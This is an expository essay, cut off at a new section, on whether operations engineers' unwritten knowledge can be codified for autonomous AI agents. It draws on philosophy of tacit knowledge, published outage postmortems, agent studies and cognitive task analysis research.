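# Can the tacit knowledge of operations engineers be made explicit enough for autonomous agents?

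## What is tacit operational knowledge, and what would count as explicit enough?

Tacit operational knowledge is what engineers who run large computer systems know and act on but haven't written down, and in some cases couldn't. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to delete a server to cut hosting costs. The server has done almost nothing for three weeks, and the inventory lists no owner or purpose for it. She has permission to delete it, but she first asks someone in finance, because she half remembers that a machine with a similar name used to run a job at the end of each quarter. No document mentions the job, and she isn't sure this is the same machine.

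The case is invented but ordinary. Nearly a decade ago, when Microsoft was preparing to move its own servers to its cloud, its engineers did not always know who owned the machines that seemed inactive. So they "essentially just turned them off" and waited for complaints, as one of them recalls in Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*. About 15% of all the machines turned out to have no use. Others, many of them for testing, were used only a few days a month or in busy seasons, so three weeks of inactivity would not have shown that they were unneeded. The "scream test", as the engineers named it, reveals who needs a machine by causing a small outage, which is a reasonable risk for a test machine but not for payroll.

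AI agents now do this kind of tidying too. *How I took down prod*, a first-hand account on the small engineering blog blendedlabs, describes an agent that removed what looked like a duplicate resource and brought the live system down before anyone could stop it. Recovery took ten minutes. The post recommends finding out why a thing is there before deleting it, which the engineer with the quiet server did unprompted. Whether anyone can give an agent that habit and the half-memory behind it depends on what kind of knowledge they are.

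### The work and its documents

Operations engineers keep computer systems available. They monitor the systems, change them, and repair them when they fail. Site reliability engineering (SRE), a practice that began at Google, treats operations as software engineering, with measured reliability targets. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the company caps purely operational work at 50% of its site reliability engineers' time and wants the rest to go into engineering projects, including automation. Automating manual work was therefore part of the job long before language models.

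Engineers take turns being on call, which means staying reachable during and outside working hours in case something breaks. O'Reilly's *On-Call* says that engineers on shift at Google diagnose the problem, limit the harm, and then fix the problem or escalate it to someone better placed to deal with it.

Operations engineers respond to incidents, which are unplanned failures or degradations of service. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes one in which a script for deleting a test cluster (a group of machines that run software together) ran with the wrong target and deleted parts of the live cluster. Engineers detected the failure at 18:27, repaired it by 19:05 and declared it resolved at 21:41. Some incidents last much longer. In April 2022, 775 customers of the software company Atlassian lost access to its products, some for up to 14 days (Atlassian, 2022).

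Operations teams do write things down. A runbook is a written procedure for a known situation: how to recognise it, what to check, what to do, whom to call. A postmortem is an account, made after an incident, of what failed, how engineers repaired it and what will change. Neither stays current by itself. In an account of a meeting of senior site reliability engineers, CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), the writer describes knowledge that sits "in a few heads" and runbooks that go stale with the next change to the infrastructure. (CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, is an industry body for cloud software.)

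An agent is an AI system built on a language model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, rather than only answering questions. In slides for SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers, Papapanagiotou (2025) gave an operations agent the same tools as the human operator: the map of how services connect, tickets, the runbook, logs, metrics, recent deployments and the register of who owns what. Such an agent can read whatever the engineer can read, but it lacks any knowledge that nobody has recorded in those sources.

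### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A person can ride a bicycle, for example, without knowing how he keeps his balance. In a later book Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell, and gave the example of a face, which we can pick out among a million others without being able to say how. He argued that a person attending to one thing relies on many smaller things he is not attending to, and that turning his whole attention on one of those destroys its meaning. An engineer can likewise glance at a wall of graphs and recognize an ordinary Monday, but may be unable to say which line she relied on.

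The remark is ambiguous. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper on the concept, points out, "cannot tell" could mean cannot tell at this moment or cannot ever tell. Much of the disagreement over agents arises because people have different readings in mind.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others leaves the same problem, because he has to apply that one too.

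Runbooks have this weakness. Even if the page for a slow database is flawless, someone still has to recognize that tonight's slow database is a symptom of another problem and that the restart in step four would make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a continuing dispute over whether know-how is a kind of knowing-that. Some who think it is reply to Ryle that his bad player has the right truths, but in a form he cannot put into practice. On either view, having the runbook does not guarantee handling the incident well.

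The sociologist Harry Collins did the most to clarify what it means to say that tacit knowledge "cannot" be made explicit. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of laser that laboratories in the United States already had working. Every scientist who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact with people who knew how, and not from written sources alone. Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, Collins admitted that his earlier writings had mixed up three different things. He now classifies tacit knowledge by the reason it stays tacit.

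*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary for business readers, adds two other causes, the effort of explaining and experts who explain badly. An interviewee in Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning* gives an example from operations, an on-call engineer who skips several runbook steps at three in the morning because she has learned that they have been wrong since a release six months ago. She could correct the page in a few minutes but hasn't.

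*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body or the brain, and it goes unstated because human senses, memory and attention are limited. The usual example is cycling. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, describes a patient who cannot report how a rash has changed because the change depends on antibody levels that no one can feel, although an instrument could measure them. Little of operations is bodily in the way cycling is, but the glance at the wall of graphs counts as somatic knowledge. Collins considers this knowledge explicable in principle, since a machine or a scientific account may capture what the person cannot put into words.

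*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. In Collins's example, a machine can take over many of a master baker's movements, but not the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Operations engineers often make similar judgements, such as whether a change is too risky for a Friday, or whether waking the database team over an alert is diligent or a nuisance. The answers differ between companies and can shift after a bad outage without anyone announcing it. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but Commoncog's author rejects that claim.

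Relational knowledge should be the easiest to write down, and there is some evidence that it is what AI systems pick up from text. *The Relic Condition* (2026), a study of AI systems built from scholars' publications, classes what those systems reconstruct as mostly relational, meaning the thresholds and rules of thumb that scholars use all the time but rarely state. Collins says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time", but somebody has to know which bit to ask for. He also warns that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike and usually occur together. The engineer with the quiet server remembered a quarter-end job, which she could have written down. She may also have felt uneasy about the shape of the server's usage graph, which she could not have explained, and had a sense of how much annoyance in finance a small saving was worth.

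### Why a piece of knowledge is missing

Engineers tend to say "tribal knowledge" for four situations that need different remedies.

Often, operational knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and an engineer with a reason to do so could record it in an afternoon. If an engineer cannot state what she knows, someone else has to watch her work or collect examples of her decisions. Knowledge may also be spread across several people. For example, one team knows that a server runs a quarter-end job and another knows that the server's certificate expires in March, but nobody knows that the March close will therefore fail. Each team could easily state its part, but no single interview would reveal the problem.

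Operations can also depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. On 11 April 2016 engineers at Google removed an unused block of internet addresses from the company's network configuration. Google Cloud's postmortem, *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016), describes such a change as harmless by itself, and engineers had made similar changes before without trouble. This time a timing quirk left two configuration files briefly inconsistent. The management software should have kept the old configuration, but a previously unseen bug made it drop every address block for Google's rented virtual machines. A trial at a single site caught the error, but a second bug kept the result from reaching the system that was pushing the change out. Site after site stopped announcing the addresses, and from 19:09 to 19:27 the virtual machines lost external connectivity in every region.

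Even veteran engineers didn't know about the risk, so none of them could have put the warning in a runbook. Within about a day of the outage, Google had planned 14 engineering changes, including an automatic comparison of the announced addresses before and after each network change. In that instance, engineers gained the knowledge in the postmortem and put it more or less straight into code.

Early laser builders copied working designs with a short lead at the top and did not know that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether they *knew* anything about the lead, even tacitly, and the doubt seems right. A computer system can similarly depend on a timeout value that engineers have copied from service to service for years and that happens to prevent an overload. Interviews will not reveal this dependence, however willing the experts are.

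### Explicit enough for what?

The Google case also shows why operational knowledge doesn't need to be made completely explicit, since experienced engineers don't have complete knowledge either. They still hadn't found the cause when the outage became total, and they ended it by undoing the most recent configuration changes before they were sure what was wrong, as they had trained to do. Some of what looks like experienced judgement is a good rule for acting before the cause is known, which an organisation can teach.

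Codifying knowledge means putting it into a form that others can store and use without the person who holds it, such as text, rules, code or labelled data. An organisation's codified knowledge counts as explicit enough when an agent using it does as well as an experienced engineer at handling routine cases, handling rare cases, and deciding when to stop and ask.

Routine cases are the easiest to check because there are enough of them to count how many the agent resolves and measure how long it takes. Counting works less well for rare cases. An agent that correctly removes 199 unused servers and then deletes the one that runs payroll has a success rate of 99.5%, which obscures the failure that matters most. Rare cases also make up a growing share of the work that reaches people. The consultancy Great Circle (2026) argues that as automation takes over the easier work, the remaining work gets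 messier and more complicated.

Whether an agent knows when to stop must be measured separately, counting both the times it acts when it should have asked and the times it asks when it should have acted. An agent that asks about everything avoids the first error but saves nobody any work. The hard part is implicit constraints, which are limits on acceptable action that an experienced engineer would respect even though no instruction states them.

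An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another because they require different things. A rare fault in a widely used database may be thoroughly documented in public, so an agent with no local knowledge can handle it well. The same agent can botch a weekly chore because the company does it in an unusual way. Stopping requires the agent to notice that it is missing some knowledge, and nothing in the files indicates what is missing.

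In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example from programming. They asked a coding agent to write a function that sets up a document-search engine, and supplied the source code of everything the function depended on. The agent's code ran without error but failed every test because it broke two unwritten conventions. The function had to put text through the project's own template before indexing, to match how the project handled queries. It also had to register its language model with a shared directory, or later stages would silently use a default model. The agent never looked for either convention, and its recorded reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed a gap.

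The agent solved 19.1% of tasks on the whole benchmark at the first attempt. Supplying the dependencies' source code raised that by about a fifth in relative terms, and adding the agent's own summaries of the dependencies raised it by only another 4.8%. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. They may still fail without noticing, though, since they would find the same lack of cues in the same files. Jiang and colleagues had tests to reveal the mistake, but in operations such a mistake often first shows up in the live system.

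People give three main answers to whether this standard can be met. The first is that organisations can capture nearly all of the knowledge that matters. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes to do this by codifying what experts know and what runbooks and postmortems record into small units for agents, and by sending requests for approval to people when a case needs human judgement. The second answer, in the line of Ryle and Collins, is that some of the knowledge exists only in practice and in the community of practitioners, so part of it will stay with people however much they write down. The third is that full capture is unnecessary if limits and recovery built into the platform keep an agent's mistakes from doing lasting harm. Snowflake, which sells protected backups, gives this answer in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day*.

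## What do experienced engineers know that their documents leave out?

All three answers depend on what the missing knowledge consists of. The best public evidence comes from outages, because when an engineer breaks an unwritten rule, someone usually states it afterwards in the postmortem. This evidence is skewed towards failures, since nobody publishes a report when an engineer decides not to delete a server. Still, published incidents and a few field studies are enough to sort implicit constraints into eight kinds. These range roughly from facts about the machinery, which someone could state in a sentence, to judgements that are hard to separate from the person or team making them.

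### Rules that the code does not enforce

Every program relies on invariants, conditions that must stay true for it to work. Programmers build checks for some of them, but others hold only because people know not to break them.

In April 2026 Meta described on its engineering blog how it had tried to collect such rules for one data-processing pipeline. The pipeline spans four repositories (separate stores of code), three programming languages and more than 4,100 files, and adding one data field means changing six subsystems that must stay consistent. Meta already had AI tools that scanned dashboards and compared problems with past incidents. But when it asked agents to change the pipeline's code, they guessed, and often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

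Some of what they lacked is easy to state. Dozens of values in the code must never be removed, even though they are labeled "deprecated", which programmers normally take as a reason to delete them. The format in which the pipeline stores and exchanges data still depends on these values. Two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and anyone who swaps the names gets wrong output without an error message. One stage of the pipeline gives a field a temporary name that a later stage changes, so using the wrong name makes a later step fail silently.

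To find these patterns Meta ran more than 50 specialised agent tasks in one session. Two agents mapped the code. Eleven more read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns make a build fail?
4. What does it depend on in other modules?
5. What tribal knowledge lies buried in its code comments?

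Other agents wrote up the answers, criticised them in three rounds, and corrected them. The result was 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each, and a collection of more than 50 unwritten patterns, with the deepest findings coming from the fifth question. (Whether such files make agents better at the work is a separate matter.)

The agents found this knowledge by reading files, and the fifth question directed them to the comments, so Meta's claim that it had existed only in engineers' heads can't be quite right. More likely, the code held fragments of each rule, and the engineers knew how the fragments fitted together and which ones mattered. Reading files also could not reveal a rule that left no trace in them, such as a promise to another team, so the 50 patterns are not a count of everything the pipeline's engineers knew.

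Meta also reports that coverage rose from about 5% to 100%. Coverage here means the share of the code for which agents had a context file, not the share of engineers' knowledge that was written down. The 100% figure covers three repositories, not four. Neither Meta nor any of the field studies of engineers measures how much operational knowledge is unwritten, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of the overall share.

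An invariant can also be written down where the people who need it may not look. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made the database write extra entries into a file used by the company's bot-detection system. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. Software on those machines crashed because the file now exceeded the software's size limit, as Cloudflare's chief executive explained in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The limit was in the code, but someone changing database permissions would have had little reason to look there.

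### Odd settings, hidden dependencies and bad moments

A setting that looks like a leftover may still be needed. On 14 March 2023 Reddit went down for 314 minutes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*, after an upgrade to Kubernetes, the software that runs its programs across a cluster of machines. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)* notes that the cluster was the company's oldest. Its network relied on a few machines to tell the others how to reach one another, and it identified those machines by a label containing the word "master". The new version of Kubernetes had dropped that word, so the network found no machines with the old label and communication collapsed. Reddit's own account, quoted in Funky Penguin's Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023), says that one engineer "happened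 to remember" that the cluster used this feature, and worked out its part in the outage while the company was preparing the postmortem.

Sometimes the odd setting is a useful fault. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop on outages, describes an automatic update that pushed a faulty web server to several hundred machines. The site kept running, though poorly, on a handful of machines whose own update process happened to be broken. This was luck, since nobody had left them that way on purpose, and the site would have gone down if an engineer had repaired them the week before.

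Hidden dependencies cause trouble both when something breaks and during the repair. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI lost ChatGPT and other services for roughly four hours after new monitoring software overloaded the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages a cluster. According to the company's postmortem, quoted on the engineering blog ahmet.im, OpenAI's services needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Stored copies of the addresses expired over the next 20 minutes, and services began to fail only then. By that time the new software was running everywhere, and the overloaded control plane was preventing engineers from applying the fix, according to iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — locked out of the control plane (OpenAI, 2024)*. An engineer who knew about the address lookups would not have taken the lack of failures in the first minutes as evidence that the new software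 was safe.

The UK Ministry of Justice ran into the repair problem when its script deleted parts of a live cluster. To restore the component that lets users in, its engineers needed a second component that updates internet addresses, which needed a third to grant it permission. The order of repair mattered only when all three were gone.

Timing and load can make a permitted action harmful. InfluxData, a database company, lets customers delete individual data points. On 13 May 2025, several batches of inefficient delete requests arrived in rapid succession, and queries in one region began to fail. According to InfluxData's *Increase in query errors reported in Azure west europe* (2025), such large deletions can put heavy strain on storage. At GitHub, which hosts code, a similar problem developed more slowly. To get a new model to users sooner, GitHub shortened the time it kept certain data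 in a fast temporary store, which sent more requests to the database. Many users were also updating their apps, which added further requests. Engineers soon suspected the shorter storage time, but they took much longer to see why the load kept rising, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO’s post on availability* (2026).

Most of this is what Collins calls relational knowledge, if anybody has it at all. One sentence in the right place would have documented the Reddit label. But the workshop's three cases all arose from interactions that no participant had foreseen. One participant proposed the name "dark debt" for such weaknesses, which nobody can see until they cause trouble. At best, veterans have a general wariness that makes them release a change slowly and keep watching after it seems to have worked.

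### What can be undone, whom to ask, which harm to accept

Before acting, an experienced engineer wants to know whether she can undo the action. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no. Atlassian's deletion of customer sites in 2022 was reversible by one standard, since every site was restored and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but the restoration took up to 14 days. Backup documentation normally records that copies exist, but people tend to learn how long a restore takes with hundreds of customers waiting by doing one. During an outage, Reddit had to choose between looking for the fault and starting a lengthy restore, without knowing how long the search would take.

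Most companies keep a register of owners, but it does not always show whom to tell or ask. Registers go out of date. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a system for investigating incidents with AI, lists ownership among the things that drift. The official owner also may not be the person who knows. The CNCF article recounts a call at two in the morning with eight suppliers on the line and a 200-row spreadsheet of responsibilities. Each supplier's dashboards showed that its own part was healthy. The cause lay in a subcontractor's data feed that nobody had connected to any monitoring.

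Not telling a colleague something can do as much harm as not asking. *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (Chan and Cooper, 2020) describes an engineer investigating failures in one service while a second engineer, on call for a service it depended on, noticed that his own was running short of capacity. The second engineer tried to add capacity but misunderstood the tool and removed a server instead. He thought the change was safe, so he did not watch it closely, and errors rose elsewhere. The first engineer had to search the logs to find out what his colleague had done, and the two shared what they knew only afterwards.

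In some incidents every option does damage. During an outage in October 2018, GitHub's engineers could have restored the site sooner at some risk to data that users had already saved. They chose to protect the data, and paused website publishing and the notices that GitHub sends to other companies' software (*October 21 post-incident analysis*, 2018). In a case from the STELLA report, one customer was sending so many requests that the service slowed down for everyone else, so the engineers cut that customer off until it could send fewer. A company can write "data before uptime" in a policy, but it is much harder to write down how many hours of downtime to accept to protect a given amount of data, or which customers engineers may cut off without consulting the sales director first. Maguire and Hebert (2025), in *Navigating Tradeoffs in Software Failures*, say that engineers get very little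 training in such trade-offs.

An emergency also changes what colleagues will accept. In April 2026, a new internal service at the social network Bluesky opened so many connections at once that its machines ran out of ports, the numbered slots that connections use. Jim Calabro, an engineer there, got the site running by making each connection pick a random local address, which multiplied the available ports. He called the fix "insane" and removed it once he had found the real cause. In *Dear researchers*, an appeal for academic help, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) comments that nobody would accept such code in normal times. Knowing when normal times are over, and for how long, is part of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Much of the choice between harms also relies on this knowledge, because the right answer depends on what a particular company and its customers will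 forgive.

### Recognising a failure from its pattern

The last kind of knowledge is the ability to recognise what kind of problem one is facing. For the best-known study of this ability, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and found signs that the officer had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At 127, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for, usually within a minute. Klein and colleagues named this recognition-primed decision making. It may not feel like deciding. The first fire chief Klein interviewed told him "I don't make decisions", according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed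 Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

A fire officer once led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what seemed to be the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers attributed his decision to the way heat, sound and water normally go together, which this fire did not fit. They also looked for context-free rules that a novice could safely follow, and found none. Even a sound rule like "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" requires the skill to recognize that the roof is about to collapse.

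The percentages are less reliable than they look. They are based on officers' memories, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the options an officer had supposedly passed over, and the researchers didn't formally check whether two of them would classify a decision the same way. The general finding is more secure, because officers probably had too little time to compare alternatives at length.

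Software engineers do something similar, but more slowly. David Woods of Ohio State University supervised the report on the STELLA workshop, which brought together about 20 people, including teams from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. Each team presented a failure it had contained. The engineers began with quick sweeps for clues, much as Klein's model would predict, but the search after that was laborious. In every case, neither the source nor the remedy was immediately obvious, and experts discovered that the system did not work as they had thought. One participant said their collective skill lay in "being able to update our model" of the system, rather than in starting with a good one. Because the companies chose their own cases and picked successes, the workshop is better evidence of how engineers cope with failures than of how often they succeed.

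Allspaw's master's thesis at Lund University, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), examines a single outage in much finer detail. Eight engineers worked on the outage, which hit the online marketplace Etsy on 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season. Allspaw reconstructed their work from chat transcripts, records of the graphs they had looked at, the times of code changes, and interviews that used such records to prompt their memories. A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. Shortly after one o'clock, a generic homepage replaced the personalised one. Over the next half-hour, the engineers traced the problem to a sidebar, then to a closed shop, and then to a company blog post that linked to the shop. The system did not store the error it got for the missing shop, so it repeated the request every time anyone loaded the page. The engineers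 brought in someone from the team behind the blog, unpublished the post, and restored the sidebar by about a quarter past two.

They had considered five hypotheses along the way, and Allspaw found four rules of thumb in what they did:

- Look first for a recent change that coincides with the trouble.
- If there isn't one, widen the search to anything that might contribute.
- To narrow it again, follow the lead that comes most easily to mind, because it resembles a difficult past incident or a recent one.
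- When changing code to repair the damage, rely on a colleague's review more than on automated tests.

Anyone could paste these rules into an agent's instructions, but the third would do little good without the memories it draws on. Ryle made the same point about the chess player. A written procedure would probably forbid the fourth, yet twice that afternoon the engineers pushed out a change without waiting for the tests to finish. We can't tell from one outage at one company how widely engineers share these habits. The first seems common, since Hochstein describes rolling back recent changes on weak evidence as a normal part of the job.

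Some of this pattern recognition can be written down. Chan and Cooper, who studied 20 incidents at Google through postmortems and interviews, describe an engineer asking what shape an error graph has. A step means something changed suddenly and stayed changed, a spike means it changed and then stopped, and a slope means a gradual release is under way. Such rules won't settle a hard case, though. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that one cause can produce different symptoms, and that incidents which look alike can have unrelated causes.

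The rest is somatic knowledge in Collins's sense, but running software differs here from fighting a fire. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes plant operators who noticed warning signs while walking among the machines and missed them when they sat in a control room. Engineers who run software, as the STELLA report stresses, never see the running system directly, only what their screens and tools show them. An agent can receive nearly all the same signals, but it may lack the years of experience that teach engineers which ones usually mean nothing.

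### Deleting one storage volume

An invented request, "delete the unused storage volume in staging", involves most of these kinds of knowledge. A volume is a virtual disk, and staging is a copy of the system in which engineers test changes before customers get them. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026), which argues that AI training data should include the conversations around engineering work, gives a similar example of an engineer setting up a tool on new machines. Some of what she needs to know is in the code, some she can find only by inspecting the machines, and the rest is in the heads of the team that enlarged the cluster the previous Tuesday.

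For the volume, a veteran might take the following into account.

| What she takes into account | Where the knowledge is | Collins's kind |
|---|---|---|
| The volume really is in staging, and no machine is using it now | Code and the live system | None (explicit) |
| An automated tool manages the volume and will create a new, empty one if she deletes it by hand | Code | None (explicit) |
| Company policy requires a backup copy before any deletion | Document | None (explicit) |
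| The last test restore from such a copy took nine hours | One person's memory | Relational |
| A load test uses the volume for one weekend each quarter | One person's memory | Relational |
| In March a colleague copied a customer's data there to reproduce a bug, and the lawyers may want it | One person's memory | Relational |
| The past activity on the volume looks wrong for a scratch disk, though she can't say why | One person's memory | Somatic |
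| The mobile team never reads the announcements channel, so someone has to ask them directly | The team | Relational |
| How close to a release is too close to touch staging | The team | Collective |
| How long to wait before silence counts as agreement, and whether the saving is worth the bother | The team | Collective |

An agent that had read all the code and every document would know the first three things. Once it had made the backup and changed the tool's settings, it would have no reason left not to delete the volume. The case is made up, so the number of rows of each kind means nothing, but the difference between the kinds is real. Any of the relational facts could be written in one sentence, yet nobody thinks to write it down until someone proposes deleting the volume.

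The collective rows are more debatable. A team could write the rule "no deletions in staging within two days of a release", and an agent could obey it. The veteran would break that rule if a full disk were blocking the release, and she would expect her colleagues to back her. A second rule could cover the full disk, but then there would be another exception. Collins and his critics disagree, roughly, about whether these exceptions ever end.

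There may also be a constraint that nobody knows about, such as a live service that reads from the staging volume because of an old mistake. To guard against this, the veteran disconnects the volume for two weeks before deleting it, a small version of Microsoft's scream test. An agent could follow that habit without knowing anything else in the table, though the two weeks could easily pass without the quarterly load test running.

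## How much can experts say when they are asked?

Much of what the veteran knew about the staging volume would fit in a few sentences, so one remedy is to ask her. For about 50 years, researchers have been asking experts to explain their work, mostly in fields other than operations. The experts' answers are useful but have large gaps, especially about decisions.

### Interviews for expert systems

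In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that solved problems in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who had to acquire an expert's knowledge, represent it in a program, and use it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Acquiring the knowledge was so slow that researchers came to call this step the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

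A knowledge engineer typically interviewed the expert, turned her answers into if-then rules, ran the program on test cases, and went back to her with the mistakes. *Interviewing for knowledge* (1986) recommends structured interviews that move from the general to the specific and mix open, closed and probing questions. Few knowledge engineers had trained for this work. Spangler, Ray and Hamaker, in *Knowledge acquisition for expert system development*, report that most of them had programming skills, which were of little use for getting knowledge out of a person. They also discuss the "paradox of expertise", in which people tend to lose the ability to describe a task as they get better at it.

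Interviews with experts mostly produced tactics. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), a review of the field, describes programs such as Mycin, which diagnosed illnesses and prescribed treatment. These programs concentrated on a single task and relied on canned tactics more often than on first principles, and often nothing in them specified the limits of their knowledge. An operations equivalent would be the rule "if the disk is over 90% full, delete the old logs". The expert who supplied it would keep the logs during a lawsuit, but nobody asked her about lawsuits. A program with that rule can handle routine cases well without being able to detect when the rule shouldn't apply.

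*Learning linear causal models* points out that many tasks people would like to give to machines have no human experts. In 2016, for example, Google had no expert to interview about the unknown bug that cut off its virtual machines.

### Going over one incident four times

Psychologists and training researchers developed better ways of asking, called *cognitive task analysis*. The website Global Cognition cites a count of more than 100 variants. In most of them, the analyst reads up on the field, uses a set technique to draw out the expert's knowledge, and then analyses the transcripts.

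Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe a version for procedures that people repeat. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about one operation. They asked each surgeon for the operation's goal, the equipment, the main steps, the reasons for and against operating, the conditions for choosing each alternative, and the standard for a good result. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six write-ups into one document and sent it back to the surgeons.

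In the *critical decision method*, which grew out of Klein's interviews with fire officers, an interviewer takes an expert through one real incident four times. The incident might be a slow checkout page on a Monday morning, with the engineer who fixed it looking back a week later.

1. **She tells the story without interruption.** It takes her 20 seconds. Orders were piling up in a queue, so she paused a reporting job and the queue cleared.
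2. **They build a timeline from the chat channel and her command history.** The alert came at 9:10. At 9:17 she wrote that she was about to restart the database, as the runbook says. She never did, and at 9:21 she paused the reporting job. She had forgotten about the restart.
3. **They go back to 9:17.** The interviewer asks what she was looking at, what it reminded her of and what else she considered. She says that the database's memory use was flat, whereas it climbs when a restart is the cure. Then she remembers that a restart last year emptied a cache and slowed the whole site for 40 minutes.
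4. **The interviewer changes the facts.** At 11:30 she would have phoned finance before touching the reporting job, because its output goes to the bank at noon. A new colleague would have restarted the database.

In her own account, she mentioned only one action. When someone asked her about the right minute, she added a cue, a danger in the runbook, a deadline and a person to call. She may have worked out some of this afterwards, because nothing in the records shows that she looked at memory use before changing her mind.

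The US Air Force has a similar method for troubleshooting called PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation), described by Armstrong Laboratory (1995). Methods like these take skilled labour. The US Navy Personnel Research and Development Center found existing techniques labour-intensive, dependent on extensive training, and usually not feasible in applied settings. A company with several hundred services is unlikely to interview its engineers about each one in this way.

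### What surgeons leave out

When experts describe a complex task, they leave out about 70% of the decisions they make, according to *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark). Other writers often change this to 70% of the steps, which is a larger claim. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) also emphasises missing judgements, analysis and decisions.

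Much of this work comes from surgeons and education researchers at the University of Southern California. In one of their studies, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three expert surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps they had drawn up with help from three other surgeons.

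| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share left out of the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list. The researchers then interviewed the same three surgeons, who described an average of 44% of the 46 steps when simply asked to recall the procedure. Prompting them with careful questions raised the average to 66%, but about a third of the steps were still missing.

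These results come from three surgeons and one operation with five decisions. The list combined several people's practice, so some "omitted" steps may be ones a particular surgeon doesn't take. Teachers also skip what they assume their students know.

Campbell's team tested whether the recovered knowledge helps learners. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual lesson on the same operation or to one based on the interviews. The second group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practice model, against 15.14 for the first, but did not score significantly better on written knowledge. Some of the practical gain may be due to teaching to the test, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson. The groups also had different instructors. Feldon and Stowe describe a related problem in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, where they note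 that earlier studies of this kind changed the lesson's design along with its content.

The figure for actions probably doesn't carry over to operations, where commands leave a record. The figure for decisions may well carry over, because a command history shows that the engineer paused the reporting job but not why she left the database alone. Nobody seems to have counted such omissions among operations engineers. The nearest study, *From Junior to Senior* (2026), interviewed five senior software engineers for an hour each and had them rank scenarios by how well each would distinguish senior from junior engineers. The ranking is a sensible way to choose what to ask about, but it doesn't measure what the answers leave out.

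Recordings can help experts describe what they do. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts video clips of coronary bypass operations and drew out 137 distinct mental processes, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. Operations teams already have similar records in their chat logs and saved graphs. The surgical figures give good reason to expect that a runbook written from memory will leave out many of its author's decisions, but they don't show how many.

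### The photocopier technicians

A cricothyrotomy changes little from year to year, but operations engineers look after systems that keep changing. The best-documented study of people in a similar position is of photocopier technicians.

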